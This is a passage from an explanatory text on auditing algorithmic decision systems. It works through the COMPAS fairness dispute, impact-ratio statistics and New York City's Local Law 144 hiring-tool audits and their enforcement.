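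Secure computing answers privacy objections particularly well, because an auditor often needs only aggregate figures. Rotterdam could have kept its fraud labels on a city computer, run the journalists' code there and released the error rate for each group. The city would have needed to withhold figures for very small groups, since a table row covering one person reveals that person's result. Nobody outside the city would have seen an individual record, and the journalists could have answered the question they had to leave open.

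Cryptography may eventually remove the need for some visits. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its inputs. The developer publishes a kind of digital seal for the model and the training data. It can then prove that it trained the model on that data or computed a published statistic from it. The paper demonstrates this on image classifiers and recommendation systems, which are far smaller than the leading language models.

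Such a proof verifies the calculation but not the accuracy of the records. Suppose a bank approved 500 of 1,000 applicants but left 100 rejections out of the log before sealing it. It could then produce a valid proof that it had approved 56% of applicants, when the true figure was 50%. The auditor would still have to count the rejection letters to catch the omission.

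## Testing the system and reporting the result

An auditor who has a bank's decision log still has to decide what to calculate from it. That choice can determine the verdict, so the auditor should make it before seeing any results. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measures and criteria for success in advance, as scientists often do, so that nobody can pick a more convenient measure afterwards.

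### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016, ProPublica examined COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for predicting reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer a questionnaire, and the software gives them a risk score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The journalists obtained two years of scores through a public records request (ProPublica, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). They matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, then checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. They combined medium and high scores into a "higher risk" group.

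| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share rated higher risk among people who did not reoffend (false positives) | 45% | 23% |
| Share rated low risk among people who did reoffend (false negatives) | 28% | 48% |
| Share who reoffended among people rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the false positives and false negatives that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied with figures like those in the last row, which show that a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same thing for both races. Other critics checked whether the scores were calibrated, that is, whether people with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed the same data and confirmed both sides' observations,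 finding that the scores were approximately calibrated but that the error rates differed between races at every reasonable cut-off.

ProPublica grouped people by whether they reoffended and checked how the tool had rated them, while Northpointe grouped the same people by rating and checked how many reoffended.

A tool usually can't satisfy both. Suppose, for example, that in each group 60% of people rated high risk reoffend and 20% of people rated low risk do, so the ratings are calibrated. But group A has a higher reoffending rate, so more of its members are rated high risk.

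| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Rated high risk | 75, of whom 45 reoffend | 25, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Rated low risk | 25, of whom 5 reoffend | 75, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Base rate (share of the whole group who reoffend) | 50% | 30% |
| False-positive rate | 30 of 50, or 60% | 10 of 70, or 14% |
| False-negative rate | 5 of 50, or 10% | 15 of 30, or 50% |

Someone could try to narrow the gap by choosing 50 of group A's 75 high-risk people at random and rating them low risk. Group A's false-positive rate would fall from 60% to 20%. But 47% of the people rated low risk in group A would then reoffend, compared with 20% in group B, so a judge could no longer read a low rating the same way for both groups.

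Chouldechova gives the equation behind this. Let *p* be the base rate, PPV the share of high-risk people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR the false-positive and false-negative rates. Then:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A, the false positive rate (FPR) is 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.9, or 0.6. If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different prevalence (*p*), they can't have both the same FPR and the same false negative rate (FNR).

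Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores with many values. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who reoffend, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't. All three can hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the predictions are perfect. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it also applies to human judgement.

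*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial way around the conflict. It adjusts the Broward County scores so that they stay calibrated, while a separate high-or-low summary has equal error rates for both races. This is consistent with the proofs because, by Chouldechova's equation, a "high" summary must then mean a different chance of reoffending for each race. Someone who reads only the summary therefore loses the benefit of calibration.

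An auditor therefore has to choose a measure based on how the decision affects people. Suppose a higher-risk rating adds 30 days in jail. With ProPublica's error rates, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about 13 extra days on average, and white ones about 7. False positives are important here. If the rating instead gives people extra support, false negatives matter more, because people wrongly rated low-risk miss out on help. The auditor can also publish the full counts, as ProPublica did, and let readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

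### The impact ratio and the size of the sample

Calculating error rates requires knowing outcomes, and an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Audits of hiring tools therefore often compare selection rates instead. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer selects 30% of applicants from group A and 24% from group B, group B's impact ratio is 0.24/0.30, or 0.80. This is exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule, the US rule of thumb for hiring mentioned earlier.

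The ratio is less certain when it comes from fewer people. Statisticians usually calculate its uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, because a ratio can't go below zero but has no upper limit. If the selection rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the groups contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the standard error of the natural logarithm of the ratio is:

SE = √[ (1 − p₁) / (n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂) / (n₂p₂) ]

To get a 95% interval, the auditor multiplies and divides the ratio by e^(1.96 × SE). With 1,000 people in each group, SE is 0.074 and the interval runs from 0.69 to 0.93. The last column of the table shows how often an audit of that size would produce an interval entirely below 1 if the true selection rates were 30% and 24%.

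| People in each group | 95% interval for a ratio of 0.80 | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.51 to 1.27 | about 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.69 to 0.93 | about 85% |
| 10,000 | 0.76 to 0.84 | almost 100% |

With 1,000 people in each group, the auditor can be fairly confident that the employer selects group B less often, but cannot tell whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8. With 100 people in each group, the data are consistent with anything from a severe disadvantage for group B to a moderate advantage, so an audit of small groups that finds "no significant difference" is usually weak evidence that none exists. At that size, one fewer selection from group B would also lower the ratio from 0.80 to 0.77, which moves the employer below the threshold.

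If the auditor has every decision from last year, the ratio for that year is exact. The interval still helps the auditor judge whether the same process would treat next year's applicants similarly.

The sample should contain enough people from small groups. Suppose a bank has 10,000 applications, 500 of them from group B, and the auditor has time to read 1,000 files. A simple random sample would include only about 50 people from group B. If the approval rates are 30% for group A and 24% for group B, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of B's rate to A's would run from 0.48 to 1.32. If the auditor instead reads all 500 files from group B and a random 500 from group A, the interval narrows to between 0.65 and 0.98. To report figures for all applicants, the auditor then has to weight the two groups by their real shares.

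*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* requires evidence of the uncertainty in an impact ratio, including any uncertainty from guessing people's race or gender. For samples under 30, it specifies Fisher's exact test, which doesn't rely on large-sample approximations.

Very large samples cause the opposite problem. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) notes that even minor differences become statistically significant with thousands of people. If an employer selects 30% of one group of 100,000 people and 29% of another the same size, the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.95 to 0.98, so the difference is almost certainly real but small. For this reason, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) counts a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio is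 below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant.

If auditors test 100 positions at the usual 5% significance level and none involves discrimination, about five will still appear to. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* therefore also reports results after a correction for the number of tests. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on invented profiles, found one ratio among 34 that was below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. An agent in a hiring task had selected 50.0% of profiles with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of black women, for a ratio of 0.774. A separate test in that setting remained significant after correction. But the study treats the ratio as a screening result, because the four-fifths rule ignores sampling error and is easily triggered by a sample as small as the 24 profiles used.

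The rule's official status may also change. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to withdrawing its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission has sent the proposal to the White House for review. Auditors could still calculate the ratio, but the 0.8 threshold might have less authority.

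### Running the test

An auditor can test a decision system by rerunning past cases and submitting pairs of invented applicants who differ in one respect. Brundage and colleagues recommend testing a general-purpose AI model with both standard tests and less structured attempts to provoke failures, since a fixed list of tests will miss faults that nobody anticipated. Auditors should also test safeguards against determined attacks, because a filter that stops a casual user may not stop a skilled one. The company should agree not to look at the auditor's private test questions or train on them.

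Before testing, the auditor should work out how large a fault must be for the test to detect it. *CleanScore* (2026) does this for audits that check whether a model does suspiciously well on the public form of test questions, a possible sign that it saw them in training. In a simulation with a real advantage of ten percentage points and 200 audited items, a simple statistical rule detected the advantage in 96% of audits on one set of questions and 100% on another. A stricter rule, which also allowed for imperfect comparison questions, detected it in only 5% and 11%.

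A strict rule for declaring a problem protects well against false accusations, but passing such a test is very weak evidence that a company's system has no problem. A report that a test "found no problem" should therefore state the size of the smallest problem the test would probably have found.

### Checking the documents against the system

Test results show how the system behaved for the auditor. The auditor also needs to know whether the auditee's documents describe the system accurately, starting with the published figures. ProPublica counted 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, of whom 990 had been rated low risk and 805 higher risk. Anyone can divide 805 by 1,795 to get the 45% false-positive rate.

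Charts are harder to check without the underlying numbers. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* complains that the company's smoothing of its accuracy curves hid differences between black and white defendants, and it redraws the curves without smoothing.

The auditor should next compare record counts before and after each data preparation step. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a serious error this way. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so it couldn't follow anyone scored after 1 April 2014 for two full years. It should have removed all of them from its two-year file.

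| | Full file | Two-year file | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not reoffended | 6,858 | 3,743 | 3,115 |
| Had reoffended | 3,473 | 3,471 | 2 |

ProPublica's date filter should have removed everyone scored recently, but it removed only those who hadn't reoffended and kept the 998 who had. When Barenstein removed those 998 people, the overall reoffending rate fell from 45.1% to 36.2%. Among people rated higher risk, it fell from 63% to 55% for black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants.

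The error did not change ProPublica's main finding. The false-positive rate uses only people who did not reoffend, and their records were unaffected, so the gap between 45% and 23% stayed the same. The error mostly affected the kind of figures that Northpointe had relied on, yet Northpointe had used the same data in its reply and missed the mistake. Many researchers had also used the file by then. A count of cases by date and outcome would have revealed the error in a few minutes.

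Totals can be correct even when individual decisions are wrong, so the auditor should trace a random sample of decisions through the records. For a loan, this means comparing the application with the data the model received, recalculating the score, applying that month's cut-off, and checking the result against the letter the bank sent. The auditor should draw part of the sample from the letters to catch cases missing from the log. If 60 randomly chosen decisions contain no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the overall error rate is below about 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 decisions with no errors.

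ProPublica checked 400 of its own record matches and found that 3.75% were wrong, often because someone had entered a name or date of birth incorrectly. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* uses public data to infer parts of the COMPAS formula and suggests that scores may also often be miscalculated. A defendant could then spend longer in prison because of a clerical error, and an audit that looked only at group averages might miss it.

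The auditor has to confirm that the audited version is the one in use. A matching hash helps, but rerunning logged cases is a better test. If the log gives an applicant a score of 671 and the audited model gives 688, the auditor has the wrong version or the wrong inputs, or someone has changed the log. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor has to compare many answers statistically.

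The same model can behave differently with different settings. Brundage and colleagues list several such settings: the model's standing instructions, its filters, the tools it can use, and the rules that send some users to another model. An auditor who tests a chatbot with a strict filter learns little about a version whose filter the company has relaxed. The company may also show the auditor a system that behaves differently from the one the public uses, so the auditor should compare test results with records of ordinary use.

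### What the report must state

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 papers on evaluating AI and proposes a standard record of the context behind an audit. In each of the record's six parts, the auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations. The table applies the record to the loan tool.

| Part of the audit card | What to state | Example |
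|---|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | Two statisticians and a former loan officer |
| What | The system, its use, the type of test, and when the findings expire | Version 3.2 at one bank, with a cut-off of 650 |
| How | The procedure, and how to interpret the scores | Impact ratios with 95% intervals, from 2,000 logged decisions |
| Access and resources | What the auditors could see, and their time, money and computing power | The full log and three interviews in four weeks, but no training data |
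| Integrity | Who chose the auditors, who paid them, and any incentives | The bank chose the auditors and paid a fixed fee in advance |
| Review | Independent checks, a contact for corrections, a plain summary and definitions | A second firm recalculated the ratios |

In this example, readers would learn from the entry on access that the auditors couldn't have traced a bias to the training data, which they wouldn't learn from a headline such as "independent audit finds loan tool fair."

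Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Thirteen reports contained nothing about access. Only three, all written by AI developers, contained anything about how the evaluators were chosen or paid. The reports from outside evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, all scored zero for integrity, although their independence was the main reason to trust them.

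The scores measure disclosure rather than the quality of the work, so a report could score 2 for review by explaining why nobody had reviewed it. Many of the 20 documents were developers' papers about their own models, for which a question about choosing an outside auditor makes less sense. Practice has since improved in at least one case, METR's 2026 report on the Hugging Face breach, which was open about its terms and conflicts of interest.

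Brundage and colleagues would add an overall conclusion, the reasons for it, any reservations, and recommended repairs. The company should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor should record the company's objections and explain how it handled them. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable inference, as financial auditors may. The board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

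### Four levels of assurance

Two audit reports can reach the same conclusion with very different degrees of certainty. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make that difference clear in audits of leading AI companies. The costs in the table are their rough estimates, and the last column gives their judgement as of January 2026.

| Level | Typical work | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost | When feasible |
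|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months of queries, with some internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months of work with partial access to model internals, logs and interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
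| 3, high | Several years of monitoring, with full access to models and staff | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including unannounced inspections and tests of hardware | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

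A level 1 audit might find that a model gives dangerous help when asked in standard ways, or that a company's documents plainly contradict its policy. It would probably miss a gap between the documents and what staff do. A level 2 audit could find that gap, or catch a company that published only its best test results, but it might miss a system it never sampled. A level 3 audit should expose most deliberate concealment. Level 4 is meant for situations in which each side expects the other to cheat, such as an arms-control treaty.

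Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for leading AI models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They acknowledge that level 1 work wouldn't count as an audit in some other industries.

Assessors have been embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that auditors can now get the access needed for level 2, at least where a company agrees to it. Level 3 also requires that the auditor be free to examine any part of the company, that someone other than the company pay, and that an oversight body be able to inspect the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues were still proposing such a body in January, and the last two levels depend on technology that needed further research.

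The levels are useful mainly because they require an auditor to state what the conclusion depends on. They are less useful as a single grade, since an auditor might have excellent access to a model but spend only a week on it, or spend a year at a company that chooses every document the auditor sees. Nobody has yet tested whether audits at higher levels find more faults.

A sound finding about one product can mislead people about the company's other systems. A developer might run a well-protected public chatbot alongside an internal version with fewer safeguards and broader permissions. An auditor might approve the loan tool at a bank's head office while some branches still use an older version. The report should list the versions and uses that the auditor did not examine.

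### When a finding expires

An audit finding applies to a particular system, which may change the next day. Staufer and colleagues want each report to state its "obsolescence criteria", the changes that would make its findings out of date, such as substantial retraining, a change to the system's components, or a new use. For the loan tool, the findings could expire when the vendor releases a new version or the bank changes its cut-off. They should also expire if the bank starts lending to a very different group of applicants, such as students, even if the software stays the same.

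Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as it tends to change. An auditor could review management and safety culture once or twice a year, and examine new models and serious incidents as they occur. Automated monitoring would cover settings and behaviour that can change daily. If an important condition no longer held, the certificate would be downgraded until someone had reviewed the change. Deciding which changes are important is difficult because nobody has agreed on how large a change in an AI model should trigger a new audit. Giving the certificate a fixed end date is a sensible backup for changes that go unnoticed.

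After an update, the auditor may need to check whether a disparity has grown. Suppose the impact ratio was 0.80 in a sample with 1,000 people in each group, and is 0.84 in a new sample of the same size. The true ratio could have changed by anything from a 14% fall to a 29% rise, so the higher figure doesn't establish an improvement. Running the same applicants through both versions of the system gives a more precise comparison because it removes the differences between samples.

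*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026), which studies paired comparisons of this kind, says auditors should set their numerical tolerance in advance and call a result inconclusive if the calculation isn't precise enough to classify it. The auditor can then collect more data or leave the old finding expired. A small test that finds no change is too weak a reason to renew a certificate.

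## A worked example from New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using a covered hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city council passed the law in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. Outsiders have since checked how many employers publish an audit, what the published audits contain, and how the city enforces the law.

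### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or rank people for hiring or promotion, if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer does one of three things:

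- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that people or other factors had reached

Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring tool. The first gives the score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, so the law applies. The second reverses the weights, so the law doesn't apply, although a low score could still keep an applicant from getting the job.

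All the duties fall on the employer or employment agency, because the city has no power over software companies based elsewhere. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer, which usually chooses and pays the auditor.

DCWP's final rules (2023) specify the figures an audit must contain. If the tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample.

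Few employers use the median as their cut-off, so the ratio for a scoring tool can be badly misleading. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 52 from group A and 48 from group B score above the median. The ratio is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 14 are from group A and 6 from group B, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.43. The law doesn't require anyone to calculate this second ratio.

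The employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer has to provide one only if another law, such as a disability law, requires it.

Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. If it means one tool, an employer could owe at most $547,500 a year per tool.

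The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, but different agencies enforce them. The published ratio might also help a rejected applicant sue. An employer with a bad result therefore has a reason to keep it private, since a lawsuit could cost more than the fines for not publishing it.

### Why a missing report proves nothing

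The first large check of compliance came five months after the law took effect. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, even though the numbers look bad. An employer with no report may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the definition doesn't cover its tool. It may have posted the report somewhere hard to find. Or it may be breaking the law because it doesn't know the law exists, is still looking for an auditor, or prefers not to publish its audit. The count of notices is even harder to interpret, because employers can send notices to candidates by email or post.

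Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a report is violating the law, because only the employer knows whether the law applies to it. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but only 6% if 300 did. Neither the researchers nor a city official with the same information could tell which is the case.

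The published reports are also a poor sample of the tools in use. Suppose 100 employers use covered tools, and 40 of them have at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. If half of the 60 employers without a low ratio publish, but only a tenth of the 40 with one do, the public sees 34 reports, of which 4 show a low ratio. That is about 12% of the reports, compared with 40% of the employers. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may help explain why nearly all of the ratios they found were above 0.8.

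The law was supposed to work partly through job seekers, who could avoid employers with poor results. But employers put their reports in different parts of their websites, and the city keeps no central collection. An applicant who finds a report still has nothing to compare it with, because employers don't have to disclose how biased their human recruiters are.

### Inside 116 published audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), examined every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The team, which included ACLU staff, spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports from 31 organisations. One report can cover several tools or types of job, and the researchers counted each combination as a separate audit, for a total of 116. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

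The percentages in the study use different units, and mixing them up is easy.

| Finding | Unit counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used records of real applicants | Reports | 75% |
| Used test data | Reports | 16% |
| Did not make the type of data clear | Reports | 9% |
| Lacked the race or sex of some applicants | Audits | 83% |
| No date of first use that the researchers could find, although the law requires one | Audits | 86% |
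| No job role that the researchers could find | Audits | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | Audits | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | Sets of results, such as one tool's results by race | 23% |

Gerchick and colleagues report that Wright's team collected 386 individual impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. This is compatible with 53% of audits having a low ratio, because an audit that covers every category contains more than 20 ratios. If each of 20 ratios had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 56% of audits would contain at least one such ratio. The ratios in an audit are not independent, and the two teams studied different samples. But the calculation shows that counting ratios can give a much more favorable picture than counting audits, so employers and critics can cite different figures that are both accurate.

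All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool favoured white applicants over a non-white group. The rest followed no clear pattern. Some of these ratios may come from small groups and be due to little more than chance, so the 53% is not an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

Auditors didn't even calculate impact ratios the same way, because they disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, but 54% of audits had at least one ratio above 1. The law lets auditors leave out ratios for groups that are under 2% of the data. Suppose a tool selects 10 of 15 applicants (67%) from a tiny group and 50% of a large one. If the tiny group is the comparison, the large group's ratio is 0.75. If the auditor ignores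 the tiny group, the large group's ratio is 1.

### Pooled and invented data

An auditor may combine records from several employers that use the same tool, including records for different jobs. An employer can therefore post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report.

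Pooling can hide a serious problem at one employer. Suppose nine employers together select 30% of the 9,000 applicants in each of two groups. A tenth employer uses a different cut-off and selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A but only 150 of 1,000 from group B, for an impact ratio of 0.5. In the pooled data, the selection rates are 30% and 28.5%, for a ratio of 0.95, and all ten employers can post that figure.

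The researchers also found what they call silent duplicates, which are identical results in seemingly separate reports. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted audits of HireVue's tools, all conducted by DCI Consulting Group, that probably drew on the same analyses. This would be legal if the data were pooled, but a reader might count the four reports as four pieces of evidence when they are closer to one.

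If an employer doesn't have enough records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, meaning anything other than records of the tool's real use. The rules don't require this data to resemble real applicants. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. When scores are random, about half of each group will score above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 whatever the tool does. In another audit, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate.

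Some companies made sweeping claims based on weak audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't appear to report how many applicants were in each group. An auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, although it didn't know the race or sex of most of the applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

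### What missing demographic data can hide

Applicants don't have to tell an employer their race or sex, and many don't. The law requires the auditor to report how many people it left out of the calculations for this reason, but not how many of them the tool selected. In several audits, the people left out far outnumbered those included.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing applicants could change each result. Take one group, and suppose first that all the missing applicants belong to it and the tool rejected every one. Then suppose the tool selected every one. The group's true selection rate must lie between the two results:

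selected / (applicants + missing) ≤ rate ≤ (selected + missing) / (applicants + missing)

Suppose a tool selected 80 of the 200 applicants known to be in group B, a rate of 0.40, and the highest rate for any group was 0.45. The published impact ratio is 0.40/0.45, or 0.89. Another 50 applicants didn't give their group. The table shows the range of possible ratios under different assumptions about them, keeping the highest rate at 0.45.

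| Assumption about the 50 people | Lowest rate and ratio | Highest rate and ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All could belong to group B, and the tool's decisions about them are unknown | 80/250, ratio 0.71 | 130/250, ratio 1.16 |
| Any number could belong to group B, and the tool is known to have selected 20 of them | 80/230, ratio 0.77 | 100/220, ratio 1.01 |
| Ten belong to group B, and the tool's decisions about them are unknown | 80/210, ratio 0.85 | 90/210, ratio 0.95 |

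The published 0.89 is therefore consistent with anything from a clear shortfall for group B to an advantage (at a ratio of 1.16, group B would have the highest rate). If the auditor also reported that the tool had selected 20 of the 50, the range would be less than 60% as wide, as the second row shows. *Auditing the Audits* recommends requiring figures of this kind.

The third row uses a milder assumption, that applicants who withhold their group belong to each group in the same proportions as those who report it. If group B makes up 20% of applicants whose group is known, ten of the 50 would belong to it, and the ratio would stay above 0.8 regardless of how the tool treated them.

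The study's main result depends heavily on this assumption. Where audits gave the number of missing applicants, the lower bound fell below 0.8 for 70% of impact ratios if all of those applicants could belong to the group in question, and for 28% under the milder assumption. Both percentages include ratios that were already below 0.8 as published.

The 70% figure comes from an extreme case that can't be true of every group at once, as the researchers acknowledge. The 28% figure uses a more realistic estimate of who the missing people are, but it still assumes that the tool rejected all of the group's share of them. That estimate is also untested, and people who expect discrimination may be more likely to leave the question blank. Both figures show that many of the published ratios are too uncertain to clear a tool, even before allowing for sampling error, but neither measures how many tools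 treat a group badly.

### Keeping track from one year to the next

The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other 12 employers may have stopped using the tool, missed the deadline or moved the page, so the problem of null compliance recurs each year. Some of the 13 new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

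Employers and auditors also tended to post each new report at the same web address, overwriting the previous one. The researchers had to save permanent copies, and dropped one report from the study because it disappeared before they had saved it properly. The reports gave no version number for the tool, so even with both years' reports, the researchers often couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because the vendor had altered the tool or because different people had applied.

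### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's auditors called the enforcement system "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt describe the findings in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, which sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick's sample, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

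DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools in the period under review, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). To find out why, the state auditors called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints. Three quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. In one case, the helpline told the caller to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Most of the calls didn't appear in the city's records as complaints about hiring tools.

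A working helpline would have solved only part of the problem, because an applicant whose employer never sends a notice may not know that a tool exists, and so may not complain. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then ran DCWP, told the city council that the department hadn't received a significant number of complaints and would continue its "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Mayuga also said the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

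DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. DCWP hadn't used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, whose technical staff could have helped.

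The 17 are potential violations that nobody has tested in a hearing, and the published accounts count different things. Timko and Schmidt count 17 violations, while Harmalkar, in *CM Won Introduces AI Oversight Bill* (2026), reports problems in more than half of the 32 audits. Both can be right if each violation concerned a different company, since 17 is more than half of 32. Even if several concerned the same company, the second review of the same documents found far more problems than the first. This resembles the unannounced re-checks of pollution readings in Gujarat, except that the re-checkers here were examining the regulator's work.

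The 32 companies were also the easiest to check. DCWP had taken their names from publications by Cornell University and the ACLU, so all of them had posted an audit that outsiders could find. An employer that used a covered tool and posted nothing would not have been on the list.

People disagree about whether DCWP could have looked for such employers. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no proactive powers of investigation, but the state auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. They suggested starting with federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints that name the users or vendors of hiring tools.

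### The city's reply and the changes in 2026

DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records of what happens to them, and more help from the technology office. It also agreed to check whether employers renew their audits each year, and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations.

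DCWP declined the recommendations that would have dealt with employers who escape notice. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations that the state auditors had identified. It argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. The concern about resources is understandable, but the argument about evidence is weak. DCWP waits for complaints, and its helpline sends most of them elsewhere, so it would have little evidence of non-compliance however common it was.

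Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies in the city to list their automated hiring tools now and decide in advance who would respond to an investigation. The Chief, a New York newspaper for public employees, reports in *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

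New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), a bill that council member Julie Won introduced in May 2026, would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP with an online portal for complaints. The office could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. Neither measure would add a pass mark to Local Law 144 or change which tools it covers.

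Levine's department clearly has more capacity than Mayuga's did, but that doesn't necessarily mean it will enforce the law more. In 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law, while the state auditors described such actions as rare and lacking in detail. A list of the employers that DCWP has questioned after finding no audit on their websites would be a better sign of change.

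### The fields that were missing

Most of these failures involve a fact that someone knew but no one was required to record. The table matches each failure with a field that would have prevented it or made it easy to spot. Several fields come from the recommendations in *Auditing the Audits*, and the others follow from the problems above.

| Failure | Field to require | Who would fill it in |
|---|---|---|
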